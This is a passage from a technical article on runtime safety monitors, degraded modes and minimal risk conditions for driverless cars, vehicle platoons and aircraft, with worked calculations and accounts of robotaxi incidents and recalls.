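The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the delay, and the third is its stopping distance from the higher speed. With an acceleration of 3 m/s², the total is 33.4 m. If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 25 m away, the car would hit it at about 42 km/h. Each additional 0.1 s of delay adds almost 3 m to the threshold, so a system with a slower monitor has to step down more often.

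The calculation also assumes that the brakes work as designed. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the threshold rises to almost 50 m, and a monitor that still uses 33.4 m will switch too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may fail in this way after a physical fault, because the fault changes how the system responds. Their version, RSimplex, adds fault-tolerant control and a monitor for uncertainty.

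### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a pendulum that a motor-driven arm had to balance upright. A small neural network was the main controller, and a conventional controller was the fallback. They approximated the recoverable region with an ellipsoid and calculated an instability index, which is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, then returned control to the network once the fallback had brought the pendulum close to the balance point.

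The monitor checked only the pendulum's current state, although Nesti and colleagues explain that a guarantee requires predicting at least one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the region to a state beyond recovery. They left the prediction out because computing time was tight and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. The omission caused no failures in their experiments, but this shows only that the margin was large enough for the disturbances they tried.

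Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues measured how far ahead a monitor needs to predict in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026). Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of a path. They calculated in advance the region from which the fallback could recover, and every 50 milliseconds the monitor predicted whether the robot would still be inside it. In 4,000 idealised simulations with injected faults, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path.

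The real robot behaved very differently. The table combines their tests on circular paths of three curvatures, with two fallback controllers used separately and together.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
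| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The mathematical model left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. Looking further ahead made up for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the necessary horizon by trial, so the original proof does not cover it. All three violations at 10 steps happened when the robot could switch between the two fallbacks and had gone straight to the faster one, which can recover from fewer states.

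They then used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the fallback intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The monitor looked 12 steps ahead. Looking 10 steps ahead had sometimes failed earlier, while looking 15 steps ahead had not. Three runs with so few interventions are little evidence of how the system would handle a seriously wrong command.

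A cautious monitor can also sacrifice much of the main controller's performance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system for driverless cars whose only override was a full stop, and which could slow the car considerably even when the learned software had made no mistake. In the paper's own design, the safety layer first sends the main controller the constraint its plan would break and requests a new plan. It overrides only if the new plan also fails the check. The paper proves that the chosen action is always safe, provided the check is sound and the safety layer still has a safe action available. Requesting a second plan takes time, which the designer has to include in *T*.

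### When a following car loses its radio link

With cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars share their intended acceleration by radio, which lets them follow one another closely. A car with only radar can't detect that the car ahead is braking until that car has started to slow. *Fault-Tolerance by Graceful Degradation for Car Platoons* concludes that, in general, the distance between cars has to depend on how good their information is and how quickly it arrives.

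When the radio fails, a car could fall back to radar alone and a much longer gap. In 2015 Ploeg and colleagues proposed an intermediate mode in which the following car uses its own sensors to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead.

A simplified model shows why this helps. Each car adds 0.2 times the error in its gap, 0.7 times the rate at which that error changes, and, if it has the information, the acceleration of the car ahead. It smooths the sum over a period equal to its time gap and uses the result as its own acceleration. The time gap has to be long enough that no car reacts more strongly than the one in front. Otherwise, light braking at the front of a long line could become an emergency stop further back.

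If the cars carry out commands instantly and the acceleration data arrive θ seconds late, the smallest suitable time gap is about √(2θ/0.7). Without the data, it is √(2/0.2).

| Mode | Acceleration of the car ahead | Smallest time gap | Distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Received by radio, 0.02 s late | 0.24 s | 6 m |
| Degraded | Estimated, 0.5 s late | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| Radar only | Not used | 3.16 s | 79 m |

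In this model, even a late estimate reduces the road needed per car by 49 m compared with radar alone. Different settings would change these numbers.

*Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* points out that the car can change its target gap instantly, but not the gap itself. Opening the gap from 6 m to 30 m takes about 12 seconds if the follower drives 2 m/s slower than the car ahead. The paper adds that the acceleration received by radio may account for about 80 per cent of the control action.

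Suppose the car ahead brakes fully just as the radio fails, and the follower brakes equally hard half a second later. At 25 m/s, the follower needs a 12.5 m gap to avoid a collision but has only 6 m. Sljivo, Gallina and Kaiser therefore treat the period when the gap is still growing as a separate hazardous state in *Assuring Degradation Cascades of Car Platoons via Contracts*. Designers have to estimate how often this state occurs and how long it lasts.

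The follower can shorten that interval by slowing down at once, because a slower car also needs less distance to stop. If it slows at 1 m/s² and both cars can brake at 8 m/s², it could avoid the collision after about 1.5 seconds, long before the gap reaches 30 m. Braking harder would shorten the interval further but might endanger the car behind.

Sljivo and colleagues built their system on one-eighth-scale model cars. If a car loses its radio, it moves from close or medium following to a longer distance, where it relies on its own ultrasonic distance sensor to track the car ahead. If that sensor also fails, the car prompts a person to take over, and it slows to a standstill if nobody responds in time. Other faults, such as a failed motor sensor, take the car directly to that last step without passing through the modes in between.

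Changing controllers can also cause a jolt. *Control reconfiguration for cooperative adaptive cruise control ensuring safety and comfort* proposes mixing the outputs of several controllers, weighted by current estimates of unknown quantities. Mixing doesn't remove the need for more distance between vehicles. *System-Theoretic Framework for Intent Sharing in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes performance loss under unreliable radio as an open problem for several communication methods.

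### When a remote operator makes the decision

A monitor can also pass responsibility to a person. In *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues designed such a system for parcel vans. It has four main modes: full autonomy, limited autonomy, remote manual driving and emergency stop. The onboard monitor, which they call a dependability cage, triggers an emergency stop if the lidar detects an obstacle in a zone around the van or if the camera image becomes too blurred. A remote operator then examines the live sensor data and decides what to do.

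If a rubbish bin partly blocks a narrow road, the operator can select limited autonomy, in which the van drives slowly and keeps a shorter safety distance. Unlike Simplex, this mode relaxes the safety requirement itself. Once past the bin, the van sends a request to return to full autonomy, and the operator must confirm that the road is clear. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks someone nearby to remove them, then checks the image before restoring full autonomy.

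Aniculaesei and colleagues tested these situations with a one-eighth-scale car in a laboratory. The monitor stopped the car for obstacles and for a covered camera, and the operator restored autonomy afterwards. They then used a full-sized electric vehicle on a test track in Brunswick, Germany. Its lidar produced more data and picked up noise from sunlight, so they had to filter the data and adjust the safety zone. The monitor also detected a translucent bag over the camera.

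In the main track test, the vehicle drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s. The paper states that the system requested an emergency stop "1 m before impact". Braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle needs 1.6 m to stop from 5 m/s and 25 m from 20 m/s, so a request that late would have led to a collision in every run. The phrase may mean that the vehicle stopped 1 m short of the object, but the paper gives no stopping distances. The test therefore shows that the chain from sensor to operator works, but not whether it works quickly enough.

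Software also checked the switching logic against the safety requirements by searching all the logic's possible states. That proof assumes negligible delays between the sensors, the vehicle and the control centre. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 4 m during a 0.2-second delay. The onboard monitor can stop the vehicle without waiting for the operator. This arrangement is sounder than the one in Tempe, where the operator was the main defence. During limited autonomy, however, the operator shares responsibility for safety and may need to stop the vehicle remotely, so delays still matter.

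### False alarms and missed alarms

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer problems but triggers more unnecessary step-downs. In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a rover drove along a corridor about 2 m wide, with lidar zones that limited its speed and stopped it near obstacles. They made the side zones smaller so that the walls would not repeatedly stop the rover. This was reasonable at the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s, but they had not validated the side zones at the rover's maximum of 3 m/s.

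Small error rates add up when a monitor checks often. A monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of 1,000 will give about 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one in 28,000 hours if the errors were independent. But real errors often come in runs, because a problem such as a leaf on a camera affects every image until someone removes it.

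The same rule delays the response by at least 0.2 seconds, so the accelerating car from the earlier example would need almost 6 m of extra room. If the sensor misses a real hazard in 5 per cent of checks, there is a 14 per cent chance that at least one of the first three checks will miss it, which makes the delay longer. Uber's one-second pause was an extreme example of accepting a delay to reduce false alarms.

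Jäger and colleagues faced a similar choice when their robot estimated how sharply its path curved. Using only a few nearby points made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused false alarms. Using many points smoothed out the noise but could hide a sharp bend, so the monitor might overestimate what the fallback could handle. They used many points on the real robot, which reduces false alarms but risks missing a real one. A designer could instead combine a smooth estimate with a separate, more cautious check for sudden bends.

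### Why switching back too soon is dangerous

A system can become unstable by alternating between two controllers that are each stable on their own. Suppose a vehicle has a sideways error and a heading error, in arbitrary units. At each step, controller A sets the heading error to zero and the sideways error to twice the old heading error. Controller B sets the sideways error to zero and the heading error to twice the old sideways error. If the vehicle starts with only a heading error of 1, either controller alone removes all error within two steps, but alternating between them, starting with A, produces errors of 2, 4, 8 and so on.

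| Step | Errors with A only (sideways, heading) | Errors when alternating A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 8, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone removes every error within two steps. Alternating between them at every step quadruples the error every two steps, because each controller hands over just after creating an error that the other amplifies.

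If the vehicle had to stay with each controller for at least two steps, the errors would disappear before the first switch. Engineers call this minimum stay a dwell time. Now suppose each mode halves a measure of the error every second, but a switch can multiply that measure by up to 8. The system must then stay in each mode for more than three seconds, because three halvings only cancel the increase. Jäger and colleagues describe an alternative from switched systems theory, which is to prove that the measure also falls at every switch.

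A minimum dwell time should delay the return to the main controller but never an emergency step down. A car that has just resumed normal driving can't wait three seconds to brake if a child runs into the road. The designer therefore can't rely on a long stay in the main mode, so the fallback has to remove enough of the error while it is in control. EASA's instruction to leave the autopilot off until the airspeeds had been plausible for 30 seconds was a one-sided dwell time of this kind.

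Separate thresholds, an arrangement called hysteresis, also prevent rapid switching. A car that steps down when the distance ahead falls below 33 m might step back up only above 40 m. If it used 33 m for both, an error of a few centimetres in the measured distance could switch it back and forth. The gap between the thresholds has to be larger than the usual measurement noise. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum left the network's control when the instability index reached 1 and returned only when it fell below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so the pendulum had to come back to about a third of the way from balance to the point where the index reaches 1.

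The best gap between the thresholds for stepping down and stepping back up depends on the system. Jäger and colleagues tried return thresholds at 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the edge of a smaller region well inside the recoverable one, and found no systematic difference. Allowing a return only inside that smaller region already separated the two decisions. They argue that this also makes a dwell time unnecessary, since their measure of error keeps falling inside the region. They proved this decrease for the fallback controllers, but a learned controller could still increase the error as soon as it regains control. Safety then depends on the monitor triggering another step down in time.

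A return threshold also can't show whether the original cause has gone. The pendulum's index falls because the fallback is working, whether the cause was a push or a faulty network. Returning control to the network is sensible after a push, but if the network is faulty, the system will keep returning control to a broken component. A designer can limit this by counting recent step-downs and keeping the fallback in charge after, say, the third in a minute. IBM's 9020 similarly kept failed hardware out of service for diagnosis.

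## When a driverless car cannot continue, is stopping safe?

A fallback controller that can only brake leaves the car wherever it stops. This may do no harm on a quiet street, but on a motorway other drivers have to avoid the car. A minimal risk condition is the stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot finish its trip. Whether this state actually minimizes risk depends on where the car stops and how many other cars stop at the same time.

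### What the definition requires

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering society SAE International. The 2018 wording, as given in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), defines it as a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The consortium points out that this definition has no test for whether a particular stop is good enough.

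*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, describes a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. BSI's first version, from January 2020, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but the June 2020 version changed this to reducing the risk. So, despite its name, a minimal risk condition doesn't have to be the least risky state available.

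The term "minimal risk condition" is also ambiguous about whether to consider what the car could have done if its makers had built it better. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) separates the attainable condition, which takes the driving system's own limits as given, from the expected condition, which does not. Suppose a car is beside an empty hard shoulder when a computer fault leaves it able to brake but unable to change lanes. The attainable condition is a stop in the lane, while the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the steering, the tyres and the road would all allow it. J3016 defines the term in the attainable sense, though people often use it in the expected sense. The attainable sense is a weak standard for manufacturers, because the less a car can do after a fault, the easier the standard is to meet.

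The first worldwide rules for fully automated driving leave much of this undecided. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, in separate votes under two treaties, and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the older treaty accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the newer one, which has no mutual recognition. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that after adoption, each country in the newer treaty starts its own process for bringing the rules into national law, and can give written notice if it decides that it cannot.

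The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", a weaker claim than "minimal". They distinguish between systems that rely on a person in the vehicle to take over and systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that when a system relies on someone who fails to respond, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition by itself.

The rules specify when a car must stop, but not how or where. The regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance describes a car that has stopped fully and applied its parking brake, perhaps with its hazard lights on. The car may be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space.

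In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE took the view that a car leaving the conditions it was designed for must at least aim for a safe location. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted that the text does not define an unsafe location or require a report when a car that cannot continue stops in one. In July 2026 the drafters removed the provisions on the chosen stop location from one part of the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they left for later the case in which a stopped car's position contributes to a collision.

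### In the lane, at the roadside or further on

The consortium prefers a car to park outside the traffic lanes whenever it can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects well enough to get there. Otherwise it should make a controlled stop in its path. With some faults, the car can instead finish the trip more slowly or on easier roads. The examples below come from the consortium and BSI.

| Situation | Where to stop | Why |
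|---|---|---|
| Minor sensor fault on a motorway | Hard shoulder | The car can still drive there |
| Damaged forward lidar on a slow city shuttle | At once | The shuttle may not detect what is ahead |
| Broken axle | In the lane | The car may not be able to hold a path |
| Main power failure in stop-and-go traffic | In the lane | Reserve power may run out before the car gets across |
| Flooded road, no usable shoulder | In the lane | There is nowhere better to go |

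In the terms used for the underwater vehicle, "stop under control" is a weakening of "stop under control outside the traffic lanes". The consortium wants cars to be able to meet the weaker requirement at every moment of a trip. To do so, a car needs enough reserve power to stop from full speed and a way to stay stationary without power. The consortium did not specify how long a car should keep trying to reach the roadside before stopping in its lane, which is a question of switching logic.

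A car whose driving computers have failed completely should still stop in its path, because otherwise it might roll on until it hits something. The consortium calls this failure mitigation. It looks the same to the driver behind as a stop made by the driving system, but the consortium does not count it as a minimal risk condition, because the driving system can no longer bring the car to one.

Speed makes a large difference to that driver. Someone who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 17 m to stop from 30 km/h, but about 101 m from 108 km/h. Traffic matters too. Suppose a lane carries 1,000 vehicles an hour at 108 km/h (30 m/s). If a faulty car waits in it for ten minutes, about 167 drivers will come up behind a stationary car. If it instead drives at 10 m/s to an exit 500 m away, it arrives in 50 seconds, and about nine vehicles catch up with it, closing at 20 m/s instead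 of 30. The slow drive is much better for a car with a weak motor, but a car that has lost its forward sensing would have to drive the 500 m blind.

An international standard, ISO 23793-1, classifies these manoeuvres and covers when a car may change from one to another. According to iTeh Standards' summary, it includes test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Reaching the roadside is usually better but harder to test, because the car has to find a gap in traffic while something is wrong with it.

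### When pulling over is the wrong stop

In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating, according to the Cyprus Mail.

Pulling over to the roadside is usually preferable to stopping in the lane, provided the car can move without hurting anyone. After a collision with a person, it may not be able to, so stopping in the lane is safer even though it blocks traffic. The car should stay there until somebody has confirmed that no one is underneath or caught on it.

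An EU rule of March 2026 takes this approach for cars that park themselves. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), such a car must go directly to the minimal risk condition when it recognises that it has been damaged. It may leave that condition once a person switches it to manual mode and drives it. These cars travel at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas, so an abrupt stop does little harm. On a motorway, staying put after every scrape would expose the passengers to fast traffic, and the car would have to tell a scrape from a collision that injured a pedestrian. Driving on after injuring a pedestrian could do far more harm than stopping for a scrape, which is a reason to stay still when the evidence is unclear and traffic is slow.

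### A city with no traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

According to Waymo's statement, reported by the Cyprus Mail, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request to Waymo's remote staff, called fleet response agents, to confirm its reading of the situation. The outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests, and the answers came late. The cars had not broken down, but they added to the congestion while they waited.

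An example with invented numbers shows how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a city has 500 robotaxis and ten agents who each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. A car stands still from when it asks until it gets an answer.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each moving car | One an hour | One every 20 minutes |
| Requests if all 500 cars are moving | 8 a minute | 25 a minute |
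| Cars standing still | About 4 | About 100 |
| Average wait for an agent | Almost none | 4.5 minutes |

During the power cut, a queue forms because requests arrive faster than the agents can answer them. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 400 cars are still moving. Those cars make 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. At that point, agents are helping ten cars and another 90 are waiting. This means 25 times as many cars as usual are stopped, although each moving car requests help only three times as often.

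Six more agents would remove nearly all of the queue, though they would have little to do on an ordinary evening. Keeping the original ten agents and halving the number of requests would have about the same effect. Waymo chose to reduce requests, saying that its confirmation process dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. It began giving every car information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed "more decisively". This keeps the cars moving but removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can do without that check, at least at dark junctions.

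Waymo's design worked for a single car, because an unsure car that waits a few seconds for advice is being cautious and barely delays other drivers. If a hundred cars do the same, they can block a district's junctions, including for fire engines. The remote staff were also a shared component, much like the airspeed probes on flight 447. One event made many cars need help and slowed the help for all of them. The parcel vans that Aniculaesei and colleagues designed also depend on a control centre whenever one stops and needs permission to continue.

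Two outside experts drew a similar conclusion. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the elevator software that stops at every floor when its dispatcher fails, wanted proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder case than the blackout because it could also damage the radio network that carries the cars' requests. If no answer comes within a set time, a car needs its own default, such as crossing cautiously and then parking on a side street.

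California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission, which license robotaxis, said they were looking into the incident. The DMV was also drafting rules that would require remote drivers to meet safety and responsiveness standards.

### A hundred cars stop at once in Wuhan

Around 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" without explaining further, and Baidu had no immediate comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Nobody reported an injury.

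Some of the cars stopped on a ring road, an elevated road without traffic lights, and some passengers were afraid to get out because vehicles were passing on both sides. One passenger, whose car had stopped after turning a corner, read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an emergency button, was told that staff were on their way, and finally opened the door and left.

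These passengers were still in danger after their cars stopped. A car stopped in the middle lane is stable in the sense that it will not move, but its safety depends on every approaching driver noticing it, and the danger lasts until somebody moves it. Even if a recovery crew can reach one car in five minutes, the wait is much longer when a hundred cars stop at once. If ten crews each needed 15 minutes per car, the last of 100 cars would not be moved for two and a half hours.

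Average failure rates don't show the risk of many cars stopping at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about one stops each day, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is about one in nine million. If instead a shared fault stops all 1,000 together once every 1,000 days, the city has a mass blockage about every three years. Each car's failure rate is the same in both fleets, so engineers can't distinguish them with a safety case that considers one car at a time.

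The public account doesn't establish what the Wuhan cars had in common. Driverless fleets usually share software, maps, data links and a control centre. A fault in any of these could affect many cars at once, and so could a deliberate attack. Designers can limit the damage by updating a few cars at a time and ensuring that a car that loses contact with the control centre can still drive itself out of traffic.

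### Cars that drove on when they should have held back

A fallback also does nothing if the car never recognises that it needs one. On 20 November 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one of the incidents behind the recall. A Waymo tried to pass a California Highway Patrol car that was weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, which is how officers hold traffic back from a hazard ahead.

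Waymo had already recalled its software once that year over a related fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes six Waymo cars that passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove into construction zones, and another seven that entered freeway lanes with active construction near San Francisco in May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the zones or had inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a mistake in rule priorities, since a car can detect the cones and still drive between them.

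That recall covered 3,871 vehicles. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) records that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect construction zones and keep out of them. Waymo had also stopped offering freeway rides. By November its cars were back on freeways and the trouble with closed lanes had recurred despite the update.

This time California's regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing its cars' behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones as well as the patrol car. On 18 November Waymo suspended freeway driving throughout the country, and the recall followed two days later, again with a software update as the remedy. The suspension put the whole fleet into a degraded mode, which was much better than a sudden halt because the cars kept working on local roads and minor highways, where driving is easier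 and stopping in the lane is less dangerous.

Stopping would have been a poor response to the patrol car, because drivers behind might not have expected a stationary vehicle. The driverless car needed to slow down and stay behind the patrol car, which requires interpreting the officer's instructions. Draft guidance for the UN rules, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, accepts handing control to the person on board as a possible response to such instructions. A robotaxi has nobody to hand control to. It can contact a remote agent, but police often direct traffic by hand when the lights have failed, and many other cars need help at the same time.

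### Crash rates and blocked roads

These incidents are few relative to the distance robotaxis cover. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. The company says they had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. If that ratio is even roughly right, keeping the cars off the road until every fallback worked perfectly would probably cause more serious injuries than it prevented.

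But a crash rate per mile doesn't include a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes, even if an ambulance is waiting behind it. Nearly all of those miles were also driven on ordinary days, so they provide little information about a citywide power cut or a failure of the whole fleet. Those events will matter more as fleets grow. Private operators in China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035, according to The Korea Herald.

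Regulators have begun to consider remote staff as well as the car. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed separating remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the car drives itself, from remote driving, in which the person drives. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive. The UN group that will take up such proposals must deliver its drafts by January 2029, and NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

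Cummings and Koopman want operators to meet additional permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. One could be a minimal requirement for the whole fleet, such as never having more than five cars block traffic lanes in the same district for longer than five minutes. An operator could test this in simulation by turning off every traffic light, disconnecting the remote agents and counting the cars that stop.

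## What are the risks of relaxing a safety guarantee, and what limits them?

A five-minute limit on blocked lanes restricts exposure, the time a system spends in a riskier condition. Exposure matters as much as the size of the risk, because engineers usually state safety targets as averages over all hours of operation.

### How much degraded operation an average allows

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) in normal operation and once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) in its degraded mode. Its designers have to keep the average at 10⁻⁸ or below. If the system spends a fraction *f* of its time in the degraded mode, the average is

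10⁻⁵ × *f* + 10⁻⁹ × (1 − *f*).

This equals 10⁻⁸ when *f* is about 0.0009. A system that runs all year could therefore spend about 8 hours a year in its degraded mode.

During those 8 hours the risk is 10,000 times higher than usual and makes up 90 per cent of the year's total, so a low yearly average can hide a high risk to anyone exposed during that time. If the system were an aircraft, a ten-hour flight in the degraded mode would have a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure, compared with one in 100 million for a normal flight.

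The fraction of time a system spends in the degraded mode depends on how often it enters that mode and how long it stays there. If a fault triggers the mode once every 10,000 hours, each stay can last 9 hours on average without exceeding the risk target. If faults turn out to be ten times as common, the same 9-hour stays raise the average risk to nine times the target. Designers can estimate the fault rate in advance, but only operating experience can confirm it.

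The system can spend much more time in degraded mode if that mode is made safer. If the mode's failure rate were 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times the target, the system could spend about 9 per cent of all hours in it, or 800 hours a year, with the same average failure rate.

### Failure targets for airliners

The FAA's August 2024 guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough, *AC 25.1309-1B*, bases the allowed frequency of a failure on its effects.

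| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The average covers the whole operating life of every aircraft of a type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 5 per cent chance of happening to any of them. The target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, so an aircraft with 100 possible kinds could have a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

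Entering a degraded mode can itself count as a failure in this scheme. If the mode significantly reduces safety margins, the aircraft may enter it at most once in 100,000 hours. At that rate, at most one entry in 10,000 can end in catastrophe if the aircraft is to meet the target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour.

Such calculations generally leave out crew error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate its probability. If the crew can recognise the warning and the necessary actions don't overload them, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. The crew of Air France 447 did not respond correctly to a failure that EASA classed as "major".

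The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. It counts several failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so the rule also covers the common-mode failures that Hitt and Mulcare warned about.

Hidden failures need a separate limit. Suppose a backup has a one in a million chance of having failed unnoticed, and the part it backs up fails once in 1,000 hours. The average probability of losing both is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the target. But an aircraft whose backup has failed faces a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour. The FAA acknowledged in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying aircraft with hidden failures of this kind.

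The new rule limits both the chance that the hidden failure is present and the risk while it is. In the FAA's example, if the hidden failure has a one in 1,000 chance of being present, the remaining part may fail at most 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If that part fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour, the chance that the hidden failure is present must be one in 10,000 or less.

The same reasoning applies to a driverless car's fallback controller, which may sit idle for months. If it fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the car tests it every 1,000 hours, the chance that it is broken can reach about one in 100. Testing it every 10 hours limits that chance to about one in 10,000. The main controller could then fail once every 100,000 hours and the car would still meet an average target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

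Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, questioned whether the FAA had justified the cost of applying these extra limits to systems that had never had them. The FAA replied that manufacturers already had to meet nearly identical European rules, so the additional cost was minimal. That is a good reason to align the two sets of rules, but it doesn't show whether the limits were worth their original cost.

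### Flying with a known engine fault

Airlines sometimes fly with known faults. In the 1980s, digital computers began to replace the hydromechanical systems that controlled jet engines. According to Prescott and Andrews, this left pilots for the first time without hydromechanical control if the electronics failed. Manufacturers therefore duplicate the electronics, usually in two channels that can each run the engine. If one channel fails, the engine works normally but has no spare channel. Under an arrangement called time-limited dispatch, the airline may keep flying with the fault for a fixed number of hours before repairing it.

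EASA's *CS-E — Amendment 8* (2025), which contains the European engine rules, sets a target for the average rate at which engines lose thrust control. Flights with known faults count towards the average. The accompanying guidance also limits the rate while a fault is present and gives default time limits for new designs.

| Category of fault | Highest rate with the fault present | Default time limit for a new design |
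|---|---|---|
| Short time | 10 times the target | 125 engine flight hours |
| Long time | 7.5 times the target | 250 engine flight hours |
| No dispatch | Does not qualify | None |

An engine essentially reduced to one channel belongs in the short-time category even if its calculated rate would qualify it for longer. The aircraft must not take off if one further failure in the engine's control system could cause a hazardous engine effect. For example, the protection that stops an engine from spinning too fast must be working.

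Suppose an engine loses thrust control 8 times per million hours with both channels working and 100 times with only one. If the target is an average of no more than 10 per million hours, the engine can run on one channel about 2.2 per cent of the time. If a channel fails once every 10,000 hours, the airline has an average of about 220 hours to repair it.

EASA then allows for errors in the analysis. In its example, the average stays within the target if airlines leave long-time faults unrepaired for up to 2,700 hours, but the manufacturer may claim only half of that, 1,350 hours, and only 250 hours for a new design. EASA explains that reliability databases cover random failures in mature components but leave out design errors, manufacturing defects and maintenance mistakes, which tend to appear only in service. On large airliners, a control system may need 250,000 engine flight hours to establish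 a stable record.

These limits suit aircraft that can fly on their remaining engines. When EASA introduced the guidance in *CS-Engines Amendment 1 Change Information*, it cautioned that the criteria may need review for other aircraft, including those with a single engine. A driverless car with only one set of brakes is more like a single-engine aircraft.

### Emergency operation in cars

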